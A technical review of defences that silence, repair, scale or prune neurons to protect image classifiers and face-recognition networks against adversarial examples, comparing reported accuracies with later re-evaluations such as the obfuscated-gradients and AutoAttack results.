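The detector changes how much accuracy the defence loses on valid images. Let *c* be the rate at which the intact network recognises valid images, *s* the suppressed network's rate, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of valid images that the detector wrongly flags. The defended system's rate is (1 − *f*)*c* + *f* *s* = *c* − *f*(*c* − *s*), so the loss is the false-alarm rate times the loss that suppression causes.

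Goswami and colleagues report the detector's accuracy at the setting where it flags valid images at the same rate as it misses distorted ones, so the false-alarm rate is 100 per cent minus the accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the suppressed network with its median filter recognises valid images 10 percentage points less often than the intact one.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Loss on valid images |
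|---|---|---|
| None (every image suppressed) | 100% | 10 points |
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 0.1 to 0.3% | 0.01 to 0.03 points |
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 13 to 16% | 1.3 to 1.6 points |
| LightCNN, MEDS, grid lines | 32% | 3.2 points |

The real loss could be larger for two reasons. Verification compares two photographs, so at a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, about 28 per cent of valid pairs contain at least one flagged image. In many of those pairs, the system would compare features from the suppressed network with features from the intact one, and these may match less well. Goswami and colleagues also found that the detector tended to flag photographs that were very bright, very dark or of exceptionally poor quality, and suppression may harm these more than the average photograph.

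The 10 points are invented because neither paper contains the real figure. Measuring it would require running only valid images through the suppressed network. The corrected results include some of the loss on valid images, since half of the test images were undistorted, but we can't isolate it. The closest to a direct test is a side result in the journal article, where DeepFool barely affected VGG-Face on MEDS. The rate was 78.4 per cent without DeepFool and 78.8 with it, so the network handled those images almost like valid ones. With the defence on, the rate was 78.7. This suggests the loss is small, but Goswami and colleagues do not report how many of these images the detector sent to the suppressed network.

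The detector also limits the benefit, because a distorted image that it misses goes through the intact network unprotected. An operator can reduce false alarms by making the detector stricter about what it flags, but it will then miss more distorted images. For a type of attack that the detector was not trained on, no setting would keep both false alarms and misses low.

### Computed attacks and attackers who know of the defence

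On PaSC, DeepFool cut VGG-Face's rate from 54.3 to 28.6 per cent. The journal article gives the corrected rate as 28.8 per cent, so the defence recovered less than one hundredth of the loss. Goswami and colleagues also tried a normalised score that compares the two maps by their inner product. It raised the corrected rate to 29.1 per cent at a 1 per cent false accept rate but lowered it from 79.5 to 78.0 per cent at a more lenient threshold, so it is not an obvious improvement, at least against this attack.

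They do not explain why the method failed on DeepFool. The detector may have missed most of the DeepFool images, or the small changes may have been spread over too many filters for silencing a few to matter. The conference paper describes a separate set of 1,680 faces for training the method on DeepFool and universal perturbations, but its table of corrected results lists neither attack. DeepFool is the only computed attack for which the journal article gives corrected rates. The gains of 5 to 20 points are therefore on visible distortions, and the only published test on a nearly invisible one shows almost no gain.

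Neither paper tests an adaptive attack, although selective dropout uses a fixed mask and so has the same weakness as the patent application's defence. An attacker could also avoid detection by keeping each layer's distance from its average small enough, and would then need to fool only the intact network. The visible distortions could be adapted without any computation. For example, a vertical black line three pixels thick fills 15 of the 25 pixels in a 5×5 square centred on it, so the median there is black and the line survives the cleaning step.

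## Universal perturbations: repairing the most affected filters instead of silencing them

Silencing a filter removes what it detects in the picture along with the disturbance. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending against Adversarial Attacks through Resilient Feature Regeneration*, keep the filters and repair their outputs. They defend against universal perturbations, single patterns that change the labels a model gives to most images. Their method ranks the filters in a layer, passes the outputs of the top half through a small trained unit, and leaves the rest unchanged. A revised version, *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2020), appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR.

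### Ranking filters by their weights

A filter's score is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, called the ℓ1 norm and written ‖W‖₁. A filter with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 scores 1.0. The reason for the choice is an upper limit on the disturbance:

‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖₁ × ‖r‖∞

Here r is the change in the filter's input, e is the resulting change in its output map, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value in a list. For example, if no input value changes by more than 10, no output value can change by more than 10 times the filter's score. Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic for a single neuron gives the same limit.

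The ranking therefore needs only the trained weights and no images. The face-recognition filter score required 10,000 pairs of images and depended on which distortions they contained.

The limit is a worst case, and an actual pattern may cause a much smaller change. A filter whose weights are all positive has a high score but barely responds to a pattern of alternating rises and falls, which cancel in the sum. Borkar and colleagues checked the ranking by measuring the largest change in each first-layer filter's output in two networks, CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) and GoogLeNet, under universal perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 10. The measured changes followed the ranking well.

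Scores from different layers are not comparable because the change r that reaches each layer is different. This is not a problem here, since the method treats half of the filters in each layer it acts on and never ranks filters from different layers together.

Like the patent application's ranking, the score ignores what a filter contributes on valid images. Doubling a filter's weights doubles both its disturbance and its output for a valid image. The top half of the list therefore probably includes many of the filters that carry the most information about valid images, which would make it a poor list of filters to silence.

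### Removing the noise but keeping the activation

To test how much the top-ranked filters matter, Borkar and colleagues added a universal perturbation to 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They then removed the noise from the output maps of a growing share of the first layer's filters, starting with the highest-ranked. Removing it from half of the filters restored about 95 per cent of the accuracy the three networks had lost.

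| Network | Valid images | Altered images | Altered, noise removed from top 50% of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

They repeated the test on layers 2 to 5 of CaffeNet and VGG-16. For most of these layers, removing the noise from the top half of the filters again recovered most of the lost accuracy, and VGG-16 always regained at least 84 per cent of its accuracy on valid images. The experiment selected filters only in ranked order, so it doesn't show how much accuracy repairing a random half would have recovered.

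Borkar and colleagues call this step "masking", which usually means silencing, but they mask the noise rather than the activation. They define the noise as the difference between a filter's map for the altered image and its map for the valid one. Subtracting it leaves the valid map, so the filter keeps working as it would on the original picture. The slides for *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* are less clear about this distinction. Their text describes suppressing perturbations in the filters' maps, while the graph's axis refers to "suppressed maps".

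The four-node example from the first section shows how much repairing nodes differs from silencing them. The table applies each operation to the nodes in order of how much the attack changed them (3, 1, 2, 4). As before, positive scores mean class A.

| Nodes treated | Altered A, noise removed | Altered A, nodes silenced | Valid B, noise removed | Valid B, nodes silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.37 (wrong) | −0.37 (wrong) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
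| 3 | 1.43 | 1.63 | −0.9 | 0.6 (wrong) |
| 3 and 1 | 1.63 | 0.83 | −0.9 | 0.3 (wrong) |
| 3, 1 and 2 | 1.68 | 0.38 | −0.9 | 0.2 (wrong) |
| All four | 1.7 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

Each further repair moves the altered image's score closer to 1.7, its value before the attack. The valid B image's score stays the same because the image has no noise to remove. Silencing works about as well as repair for the first node, but silencing each additional node removes more of the signal.

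Removing the noise exactly requires the valid version of the same image, which a defender under attack does not have. The experiment measures what a perfect repair would achieve, but a usable defence has to estimate the valid maps from the altered ones.

### The regeneration units

Borkar and colleagues make this estimate with what they first called defender units and later feature regeneration units. Each unit follows one layer of the network, taking the output maps of the top-ranked half of that layer's filters and returning the same number of repaired maps. These rejoin the untouched maps from the other half before the next layer.

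Each unit is a stack of four convolutional layers. The first and last combine the maps at each position separately, and the middle two also use neighbouring positions in a 3 by 3 square. A shortcut adds the unit's input to the output of the four layers, so the layers only have to compute a correction to the maps.

A unit that repairs N maps has about 20N² weights in its default form. For a layer of 64 filters, N is 32 and the unit has roughly 20,000 weights. The units for VGG-16 have 1.6 million weights in total, compared with 131 million in the network, according to *Selective feature regeneration*, the project's code page. In GoogLeNet, the units add 1.4 million weights to the network's 6.9 million.

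Training adjusts only the units and leaves the network's own weights fixed. Each training batch mixes valid and altered images, and the units are adjusted to reduce the network's classification errors on both. The repaired maps therefore do not have to match the valid maps exactly, as long as the network classifies the image correctly. Including valid images discourages the units from changing maps that have nothing wrong with them, so the defence works without a detector like the one in selective dropout.

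Training requires many universal perturbations, which are slow to compute. Borkar and colleagues computed 25 and made 2,000 synthetic ones from them. To make each synthetic perturbation, they started from a blank pattern and repeatedly blended in one of the 25, chosen at random and with a random weight, until the result reached a minimum overall strength. Each of the 25 changes any pixel by at most 10, and so does any weighted average of them, so the synthetic ones stay within the attack's limit. Training on them took four passes through ImageNet on one graphics processor.

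The method uses at most six units per network. In GoogLeNet, using more than two units made no significant difference. In VGG-16, results improved up to six units and then fell slightly, perhaps because the extra units overfitted the training data.

### Accuracy with and without the units

The main measure in this work is restoration accuracy, which is the defended network's accuracy on a set of half valid and half altered images, divided by the undefended network's accuracy on valid images. It can be high even without a defence, because half of the test images are unaltered. Undefended CaffeNet scores 59.6 per cent although it classifies only 10.9 per cent of altered images correctly.

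Borkar's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Deep Learning Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2020), reports restoration accuracy (accuracy on the mixed set of valid and altered images) and accuracy on altered images alone for five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It does not separately report the defended networks' accuracy on valid images, so the third column of the table gives this as twice the restoration accuracy minus the accuracy on altered images. All figures are percentages.

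| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, with units (calculated) | Altered, no defence | Altered, with units | Restoration accuracy, with units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4 | 55.9 | 10.9 | 54.2 | 97.6 |
| VGG-F | 58.4 | 57.9 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 96.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6 | 67.8 | 26.0 | 65.3 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 24.0 | 65.5 | 96.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 | 76.1 | 98.2 |

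Accuracy on valid images drops by less than one point for every network except VGG-16, where it drops by about two. The VGG-16 figure is the least certain, because the same calculation overestimates that network's known clean accuracy without the defense by 0.8 points, but is within 0.2 points for the others.

On ResNet-152, Borkar also tested the feature denoising of Xie and colleagues, which cleans every map and retrains the whole network, and it had a restoration accuracy of 81.9 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the units, because they were trained against this type of attack, whereas the denoising network was trained against perturbations computed for individual images.

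### Other attacks and attackers who know of the defence

The units trained on perturbations made for one network often, but not always, work against perturbations made for another. Defended GoogLeNet kept at least 63.7 per cent accuracy whichever of the five networks the perturbation was computed for. On CaffeNet, a perturbation computed for VGG-16 reduced accuracy to 43.1 per cent without the units and 45.7 per cent with them, so the defence recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

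The benefit shrinks gradually as patterns get stronger. When Borkar raised the limit on pixel changes from 10 to 25 without retraining the units, CaffeNet's restoration accuracy fell from 97.6 to 85.4 per cent. If its clean accuracy stayed at 55.9 per cent, it would classify about 40 per cent of altered images correctly, compared with 2 per cent for the undefended network.

The units gave mixed results against attacks computed separately for each image. In the 2019 tests on CaffeNet, they raised restoration accuracy from 61.1 to 91.8 per cent against DeepFool, where selective dropout had recovered almost nothing. Against an attack that takes many small steps to increase the network's error, they raised it only from 55.3 to 58.4 per cent. In both cases the attacker computed the changes for the undefended network.

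Borkar and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which an attacker with full access to CaffeNet and its units tried to compute a universal perturbation that would change 85 per cent of labels. The same procedure eventually changed 90 per cent of labels on the undefended network, but levelled off at 78 per cent on the defended one after 20 passes through the data. The defence still failed on most images, though they present the result as resistance because the attack missed its target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled their own retrained network about as often.

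Borkar proposes further training on perturbations computed against the defended network, and the code page describes separate models for this purpose. An attacker who obtains the new units can repeat the procedure on them, so each round of training needs its own test.

The defence works much better when the attacker knows the method but not the network. To simulate this, Borkar and colleagues computed perturbations against one defended network and applied them to another. Restoration accuracy stayed between 88.9 and 96.3 per cent.

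### Treating half of the filters

Neither the paper nor the dissertation compares repairing filters with silencing the same ones, but the networks would probably do much worse with them silenced. A first layer of 96 filters, as in AlexNet, would lose 48, and the network would have to recognise every picture, valid or altered, with the other half. In the face-recognition experiments, silencing even 10 per cent of the filters in three layers reduced accuracy too much on the poorer photographs.

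The dissertation indirectly supports this inference. In DeepCorrect, an earlier method for blurred and noisy images, Borkar ranked each filter by how much accuracy the network regained when he replaced the filter's distorted output with its undistorted one. The swap exactly repairs one filter at a time, and the accuracy regained reflects both how badly the distortion affects that filter and how much the network depends on it. For blur, the top-ranked half of the filters in AlexNet's first layer mainly detected edges and contours, and a network that lost them would struggle with sharp photographs too.

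The DeepCorrect experiments also show that the ranking still matters when filters are repaired. Correction units trained on the most susceptible 50 per cent of filters in a layer did better than units trained on the least susceptible 75 per cent. But a ranking mistake probably does less harm than it would with silencing, because a correction unit can leave the maps of a filter that needs no repair almost unchanged.

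The number of repaired filters therefore plays a different role from N in the patent application. Borkar expects accuracy to improve as the repaired share grows, and he chose 50 per cent because the noise-removal experiment suggested that it was enough. Silencing has to stop before the lost signal outweighs the removed noise, whereas repair is limited mainly by the computation needed to train and run the units. In DeepCorrect, the units raised the work of classifying one image with the 18-layer network ResNet-18 from 1.8 billion arithmetic operations to between 2.9 and 3.5 billion, although a version with compressed layers brought it back to 1.8 billion with little loss of accuracy.

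## Turning down the most sensitive tenth of neurons in VGG-16

A defender can also multiply a neuron's output by a fixed number slightly below 1, which needs no repair units and keeps most of the neuron's signal. In the four-node example, halving node 3's output let the network classify all three images correctly. Zhang and colleagues tried scaling on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Goswami and colleagues had varied how many filters to silence, but Zhang and colleagues always suppressed the most sensitive tenth of neurons and varied how strongly. They wanted to learn what sensitive neurons do, and the result led them away from suppression as a defence.

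### The sensitivity score

Written as a formula, the sensitivity score of a filter F is:

σ(F) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/d) ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁

Here F(xᵢ) is the filter's output map for valid image *i*, and F(xᵢ′) is its map for the adversarial version. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences over the map, d is the number of positions in the map, and n is the number of image pairs. For example, if a map with four positions changes from 1, 0, 2, 1 to 1, 3, 2, 2, the absolute differences add up to 4, and dividing by the four positions gives a score of 1 for that pair.

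The division by d appears in the 2020 journal version but not in the 2019 preprint. Without it, the score favours layers with large maps, as the face-recognition filter score does.

The list of sensitive neurons contains the top tenth of each layer, which is 6 of the 64 filters in the first layer and 51 of the 512 in the last. The adversarial images come from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in many small steps to increase the network's error and trims the total change back to the permitted size after each step.

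The list of sensitive filters depends on which class the attacker wants the network to choose, especially in later layers. Zhang and colleagues made 9,000 pairs for each of the ten target classes. In the first convolutional layer, the sensitive filters were almost the same for every target. In the thirteenth, the lists of about fifty filters for the first two targets share only ten, while two random lists would share about five. A fixed mask could therefore suit many attacks in the early layers, but in the late layers a mask built for one target would miss most of the filters that another target disturbs.

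### Lowering the outputs step by step

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10 per cent of neurons by a coefficient β. At β = 1.0, the network is unchanged and correctly classifies 89.2 per cent of valid images and 0 to 8 per cent of adversarial images, depending on the attack.

As β falls from 1.0, accuracy on adversarial images rises at first, while accuracy on valid images drops steeply. A factor of 0.95 already improves robustness somewhat and reduces accuracy on valid images less than stronger suppression. Robustness is near its best at about 0.85 and declines at lower values, and at about 0.7 the network fails on valid and adversarial images alike. Zhang and colleagues plot the two curves without giving the accuracy at each value of β, so it's hard to judge whether any setting would be worth using. They also report results only for suppressing a tenth of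 the neurons.

An example with invented numbers illustrates one way such curves could arise. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for a valid image and 12 for the adversarial version. With β at 0.85, the outputs become 8.5 and 10.2, so the adversarial output is close to the 10 the next layer would normally receive, but the valid output is 1.5 too low. With β at 0.7, they become 7.0 and 8.4, and both are too low.

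Even so, it is surprising that reducing a tenth of the neurons by 30 per cent wrecks the network. The preprint does not state how many layers the scaling covers, and the number could explain the collapse. If it covers all 13 convolutional layers, a signal that passes only through sensitive neurons shrinks to 12 per cent of its size at β = 0.85 (0.85¹³) and to 1 per cent at β = 0.7. Most signals pass through a mixture of neurons and shrink less. Suri and Evans did far less damage by removing a fifth of the neurons in a single layer, although they ranked the neurons differently.

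Zhang and colleagues also do not say in the preprint whether they recomputed the adversarial images for each value of β. If they reused images made for the unchanged network, part of the gain may not depend on which neurons were suppressed. Attacks often stop as soon as an image is misclassified, so almost any small change to the network could return some of those images to the correct class.

### Sensitive, large or important

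Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitive neurons extract strong semantic features, meaning they carry much of the information the network uses to recognise ordinary pictures. The experiment has no comparison group, so the drop in clean accuracy shows that the network depends on these neurons, but not that it depends on them more than on others. Scaling a random tenth of the neurons by the same factors would be a useful comparison, and scaling the tenth with the largest outputs on valid images would be a better one.

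The second group matters because the score, like the patent application's ranking, favours neurons with large outputs. The top tenth may therefore be mostly neurons that are simply very active, and turning those down would hurt a network whether or not they were unusually sensitive to attack. The journal version introduces a "sensitivity ratio" that corrects for the size of the output, but Zhang and colleagues did not use it to choose the neurons they scaled down.

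They did compare sensitivity with each neuron's direct contribution to the error, and found a large overlap between the top 20 neurons by each measure. In the journal version, the rank correlation between the two measures averages a moderate 0.428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The comparison also covers only contributions to the wrong answer, and a neuron may contribute a lot to the wrong answer but little to the right one.

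Another piece of evidence is close to circular. Zhang and colleagues took the three most and the three least sensitive neurons in a late layer and marked the image regions each one responded to. Under attack, the regions for the sensitive neurons shifted to the background, while those for the others hardly moved. But they had selected the sensitive neurons because their outputs changed most, so a visible shift is unsurprising.

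Later work suggests that the most sensitive neurons include both some that support the right answer and some that count against it. In *CIFS* (2021), valid images strongly activated the channels of an ordinary ResNet-18 that support the right answer, while adversarial images amplified channels that count against it. *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in VGG-19, using 500 valid images and their adversarial versions. Across several attacks, the neurons that contributed most to the predicted class lost influence and those that contributed least gained it.

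The score ranks both kinds highly, as the patent application's ranking does, but suppression helps only with the amplified ones. The experiment applies the same β to both, which may be one reason clean accuracy falls so much as robustness improves.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

The rival measure of Suri and Evans, the smallest change in a neuron's output that flips the answer, is written Δ. For the last layer before the class scores, it has a simple formula:

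Δ(i, x) = (s_y − s_r) / (W_ir − W_iy)

The numerator is the correct class's lead, where s_y is the score of the correct class for image *x* and s_r is the score of a rival class. W_ir and W_iy are the weights from neuron *i* to the rival and correct classes. If the neuron's output rises by 1, the lead shrinks by W_ir − W_iy, so dividing the lead by this difference gives the rise that would erase it. If the result is negative, the output has to fall instead. A neuron is sensitive if the absolute value of Δ is small.

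For a given image and rival class, the lead is the same for every neuron, so the neurons' order depends only on the weights. Zhang and colleagues' score depends only on how much the outputs change, not on the weights that follow. The damage an attack does through a last-layer neuron is the change in its output times the difference in weights. The invented example below has three neurons and a lead of 2.0, and the attack raises all three outputs.

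| Neuron | Difference in weights | Rise needed to flip the answer (Δ) | Rise under attack | Loss of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.1 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| R | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The total loss is 2.1, so the answer flips. An operator who could treat only one neuron would choose P using Suri and Evans' measure or Q using Zhang and colleagues' score, but R caused about three-quarters of the loss.

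The activation score changes with the attack. The Δ measure needs no attack, but it can pick out a neuron whose output no real image would move far enough. Suri and Evans found a related problem among the least sensitive neurons. When they ranked the 512 neurons in this layer from most to least sensitive, attacks on single neurons became less successful down to about the 400th, then showed no clear pattern because the remaining neurons' outputs hardly vary from image to image.

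Suri and Evans tested whether Δ identifies real weaknesses by altering images to push one chosen neuron by its Δ. Against an ordinary VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by about 3 per cent of the brightness range, targeting the most sensitive neuron succeeded on 34.1 per cent of images. Trying the top 4 in turn succeeded on 74.9 per cent, and trying the top 16 succeeded on 99.9 per cent, the same as PGD against the whole network. An attacker can therefore exploit the top-ranked neurons, but this doesn't show that silencing them would help. In their own pruning test, silencing them made the network worse.

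### Stabilising neurons in training

The β experiment left Zhang and colleagues with neurons that contribute to errors under attack but that the network cannot do without. They also found that adversarial training makes neurons much less sensitive, most of all the top tenth. This suggested training the sensitive neurons to respond alike to a valid image and its adversarial version, so that they could keep their normal outputs. They call the method sensitive neuron stabilising. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

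classification error + λ Σ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁

The sum covers the sensitive neurons in the chosen layers, and λ (lambda) weights the penalty. A neuron that output zero for every image would have no penalty, but the classification error would rise if the network needs that neuron. Zhang and colleagues chose the neurons once, from the ordinary network. They froze the first seven convolutional layers and trained the other six with λ = 5. In the "combined" version, they replaced the classification error with the adversarial training objective.

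The preprint's results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 are below, in per cent. The single-step attack, from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel by the permitted amount at once. PGD took ten steps. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under single-step attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Stabilising, top tenth | 91.3 | 42.7 | 17.0 |
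| Stabilising, all neurons | 90.7 | 35.3 | 9.3 |
| Adversarial training | 85.2 | 47.0 | 46.0 |
| Combined, top tenth | 87.2 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

Stabilising alone raised clean accuracy slightly, which no setting of β did, but the network still misclassified five in six images under PGD. Most of the robustness in the combined version came from adversarial training. Stabilising added 2.4 points under PGD and 2.1 points of clean accuracy. The gains were similar for AlexNet on 200 ImageNet classes, where the combined version scored 28.5 per cent under PGD, compared with 26.4 for adversarial training alone.

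Stabilising the top tenth of neurons worked better than stabilising all of them, which is the closest the preprint comes to testing the ranking. But the penalty is a sum over neurons, so unless Zhang and colleagues lowered λ for the larger group, the penalty was also much stronger, and that alone could explain the worse result. They did not try stabilising a random tenth.

Lower sensitivity may also fail to bring higher accuracy on other kinds of altered images. When Zhang and colleagues added artificial fog, the adversarially trained network was more sensitive than the ordinary one in most layers. The preprint reports that it was also more accurate on foggy images, at 55.6 per cent against 33.6, and presents this as confirmation that less sensitive networks are more robust. The printed figures contradict that claim, though they may have been swapped.

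### Later tests

These gains were competitive in 2019, but the attack used to measure them was fairly weak. It took ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the permitted change. If it started from the original image, a pixel could reach its limit only when all ten steps moved it in the same direction.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one of 49 cases, and more than 10 points lower in 13. The public ranking *RobustBench* (2020) then made AutoAttack its standard test. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) includes PGD in a group of attacks, most of which overestimate robustness. There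 seems to be no published AutoAttack result for a stabilised network, so the 48.5 per cent is best read as an upper limit.

In an example from Suri and Evans, PGD overstated the robustness of a network trained to be less sensitive. They trained a VGG-19 with a penalty based on their own measure, and it kept a clean accuracy of 92.9 per cent. PGD, run for 100 steps from 20 starting points, fooled it 49.5 per cent of the time. Attacking its 16 most sensitive neurons, normally the weaker attack, succeeded 66.9 per cent of the time.

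Chen and colleagues compared stabilising with their own defence, using a version they wrote from the published description. Stabilising lowered clean accuracy by between 2 and 10.5 points on all eight image networks they tried. On VGG-19 for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.0 to 82.3 per cent, compared with a loss of 2 points in the preprint's combined version. Their reimplementation may have been less well tuned than the original.

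The stabilised VGG-19 correctly classified 90.1 per cent of Chen and colleagues' PGD images, compared with 68.1 per cent for a network trained by Suri and Evans' method. But Chen and colleagues computed these images against the undefended network and allowed changes about ten times as large as those in the preprint. A score that high under such large changes probably means that the images transferred poorly to the retrained network, and it gives little indication of how the network would do against an attack computed for it.

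## Zeroing chosen afresh for each image: stochastic activation pruning and k-winners-take-all

The VGG-16 experiments showed that a fixed mask can miss many of the neurons that a particular attack disturbs. Two other defences select the activations to zero separately for each image. Stochastic activation pruning keeps activations at random, favouring large ones, and k-winners-take-all keeps the k largest in each layer.

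Both defences choose which neurons to keep by the size of their activations for the current image, not by a sensitivity score, so the defender needs no pairs of valid and altered images. But an attack that raises a neuron's output also makes that neuron more likely to be kept. In the four-node example from the first section, the attack raised node 3 from 0.2 to 2.0. Keeping only the two largest activations of the altered A image leaves nodes 3 and 4, and the score falls from −0.37 to −1.62, further on the wrong side.

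### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) start from game theory, where a player with predictable moves is often easier to beat. They therefore make the defender's choice of neurons random. Their method works on a trained network without retraining it, and treats each layer as follows:

1. The software divides the absolute value of each activation by the layer's total, which gives the activation's share, p.
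2. It draws activations r times. Each has a chance p of coming up at every draw, and the same one can come up more than once.
3. It sets to zero every activation that never came up.
4. It divides each survivor by its chance of coming up at least once, which is 1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

The division in step 4 makes up for the runs in which the activation is zero, so the activation's average over many runs equals its original value. The table shows the calculation for an invented layer with four activations.

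| Activation | Share (p) | Chance of survival, 4 draws | Output if it survives | Chance of survival, 8 draws | Output if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 87% | 4.6 | 98% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 76% | 3.9 | 94% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 59% | 3.4 | 83% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 34% | 2.9 | 57% | 1.8 |

The number of draws controls how much is suppressed, as N does in the patent application, except that more draws mean less suppression. Dhillon and colleagues set it as a percentage of the layer's size. It can exceed 100 per cent because the same neuron can be drawn more than once, and at 100 per cent a large layer keeps at most about 63 per cent of its neurons. With very many draws the network behaves like the original, and with few draws it loses accuracy on valid images. Each run gives a slightly different output, so the software averages several runs.

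On CIFAR-10, the small network ResNet-20 classified 89.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly without pruning and 83.3 per cent with pruning at 100 per cent. For an adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 75.0 to 74.1 per cent. Dhillon and colleagues also applied the same setting to networks trained to play six Atari video games, and scores on unaltered screens fell by between 4.5 and 65.8 per cent, depending on the game.

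The gains on altered images looked large. The next table shows ResNet-20's percentage accuracy under an attack that takes many small steps, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Largest change per pixel | No pruning | Pruning, images made for the pruned network | Pruning, images made for the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
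| 4 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

The last two columns show the attack on the pruned network doing less damage than the images made for the unpruned network. A competent attack should do at least as much, because an attacker who knows about the pruning can always use those images. Dhillon and colleagues explain that attacks on the pruned network are noisier and need much more computation. That is a reason to think the attack was failing, which makes 76.7 per cent a poor estimate of the defence's strength.

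### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, change the rule that turns a neuron's total into its output. The usual rule sets negative totals to zero, while theirs keeps the k largest totals in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In a convolutional layer, they rank the totals from every position of every filter's map together, so part of a map can be kept while the rest is set to zero.

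Because layers differ in size, k is set to a fraction γ (gamma) of the number of values in the layer, rounded down. With γ at 0.1, a layer of 8,000 values keeps 800. Unlike stochastic activation pruning, the method requires training the network with the rule in place. Training is slow when γ is 0.2 or less, so Xiao and colleagues start with a larger fraction and lower it in small steps, with two more passes through the training images at each step.

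They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 per pixel. Robust accuracy is their worst-case accuracy across five attacks, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Rule | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usual | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Keep 20% | 91.7 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary | Keep 10% | 89.3 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial | Usual | 83.5 | 43.6 |
| Adversarial | Keep 20% | 81.4 | 47.4 |
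| Adversarial | Keep 10% | 78.9 | 50.7 |

Reducing the share of active neurons from 20 to 10 per cent lowers clean accuracy by about 2.5 points and raises reported robustness by 3 to 9 points. Below about 10 per cent, both accuracy and robustness drop sharply. This is the same over-squelch described in the patent application, although this network had been trained to work with few active neurons.

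Xiao and colleagues wanted a network whose adversarial images are hard to find, and did not claim that it had fewer of them. Most attacks rely on the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the network's error would rise if that pixel changed slightly. With k-winners-take-all, a tiny change to the image can push one neuron out of the top k and bring in another, which makes the output jump in a way that the gradient just before the jump does not reflect. Suppose k is 2 and a layer's largest totals are 2.00, 1.51 and 1.50, which the next layer multiplies by 1, 1 and −1. The next layer receives 2.00 + 1.51 = 3.51. If the third total rises to 1.52, it replaces the second, and the next layer receives 2.00 − 1.52 = 0.48.

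### Why the first scores were too high

In both defences, the zeroing makes the gradient unreliable for an attacker. Random pruning changes the gradient from run to run, so the gradient from a single run is partly random. In a k-winners-take-all network the gradient is correct, but only until the next jump in the network's output. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted the correct class's lead over its nearest rival and found repeated jumps within changes of 0.1 per cent of the input range. If an attack fails because the gradient is unreliable, the tester counts the image as robustly classified, even though an adversarial version may still exist within the permitted change.

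Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found it in seven, including stochastic activation pruning. Attacks designed for these seven defeated six completely and one partly. One warning sign they list is that an attack without access to the network's gradients does better than an attack with full access. The table for the pruned ResNet-20 shows a similar sign.

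The 2018 attack cut the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0 per cent with changes of up to 8, but it was tested on a faulty copy of the defence. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) report that the copy left out the averaging over runs. To keep clean accuracy at about 83 per cent, Carlini had doubled the number of draws, which weakened the defence. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack mostly failed, even after more than 10,000 steps. Images made for the unpruned network fooled it more often, which was again a warning sign. An attack adapted to the correct version then cut accuracy to 0.1 per cent.

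Tramèr and colleagues re-tested k-winners-take-all on the networks that Xiao and colleagues released, with γ at 0.1. The original tests used only 20 to 40 steps and no repeated attempts.

| Defence | Claimed robust accuracy | Accuracy on re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | 76.7% (changes up to 4) | 0.1% (changes up to 8) |
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
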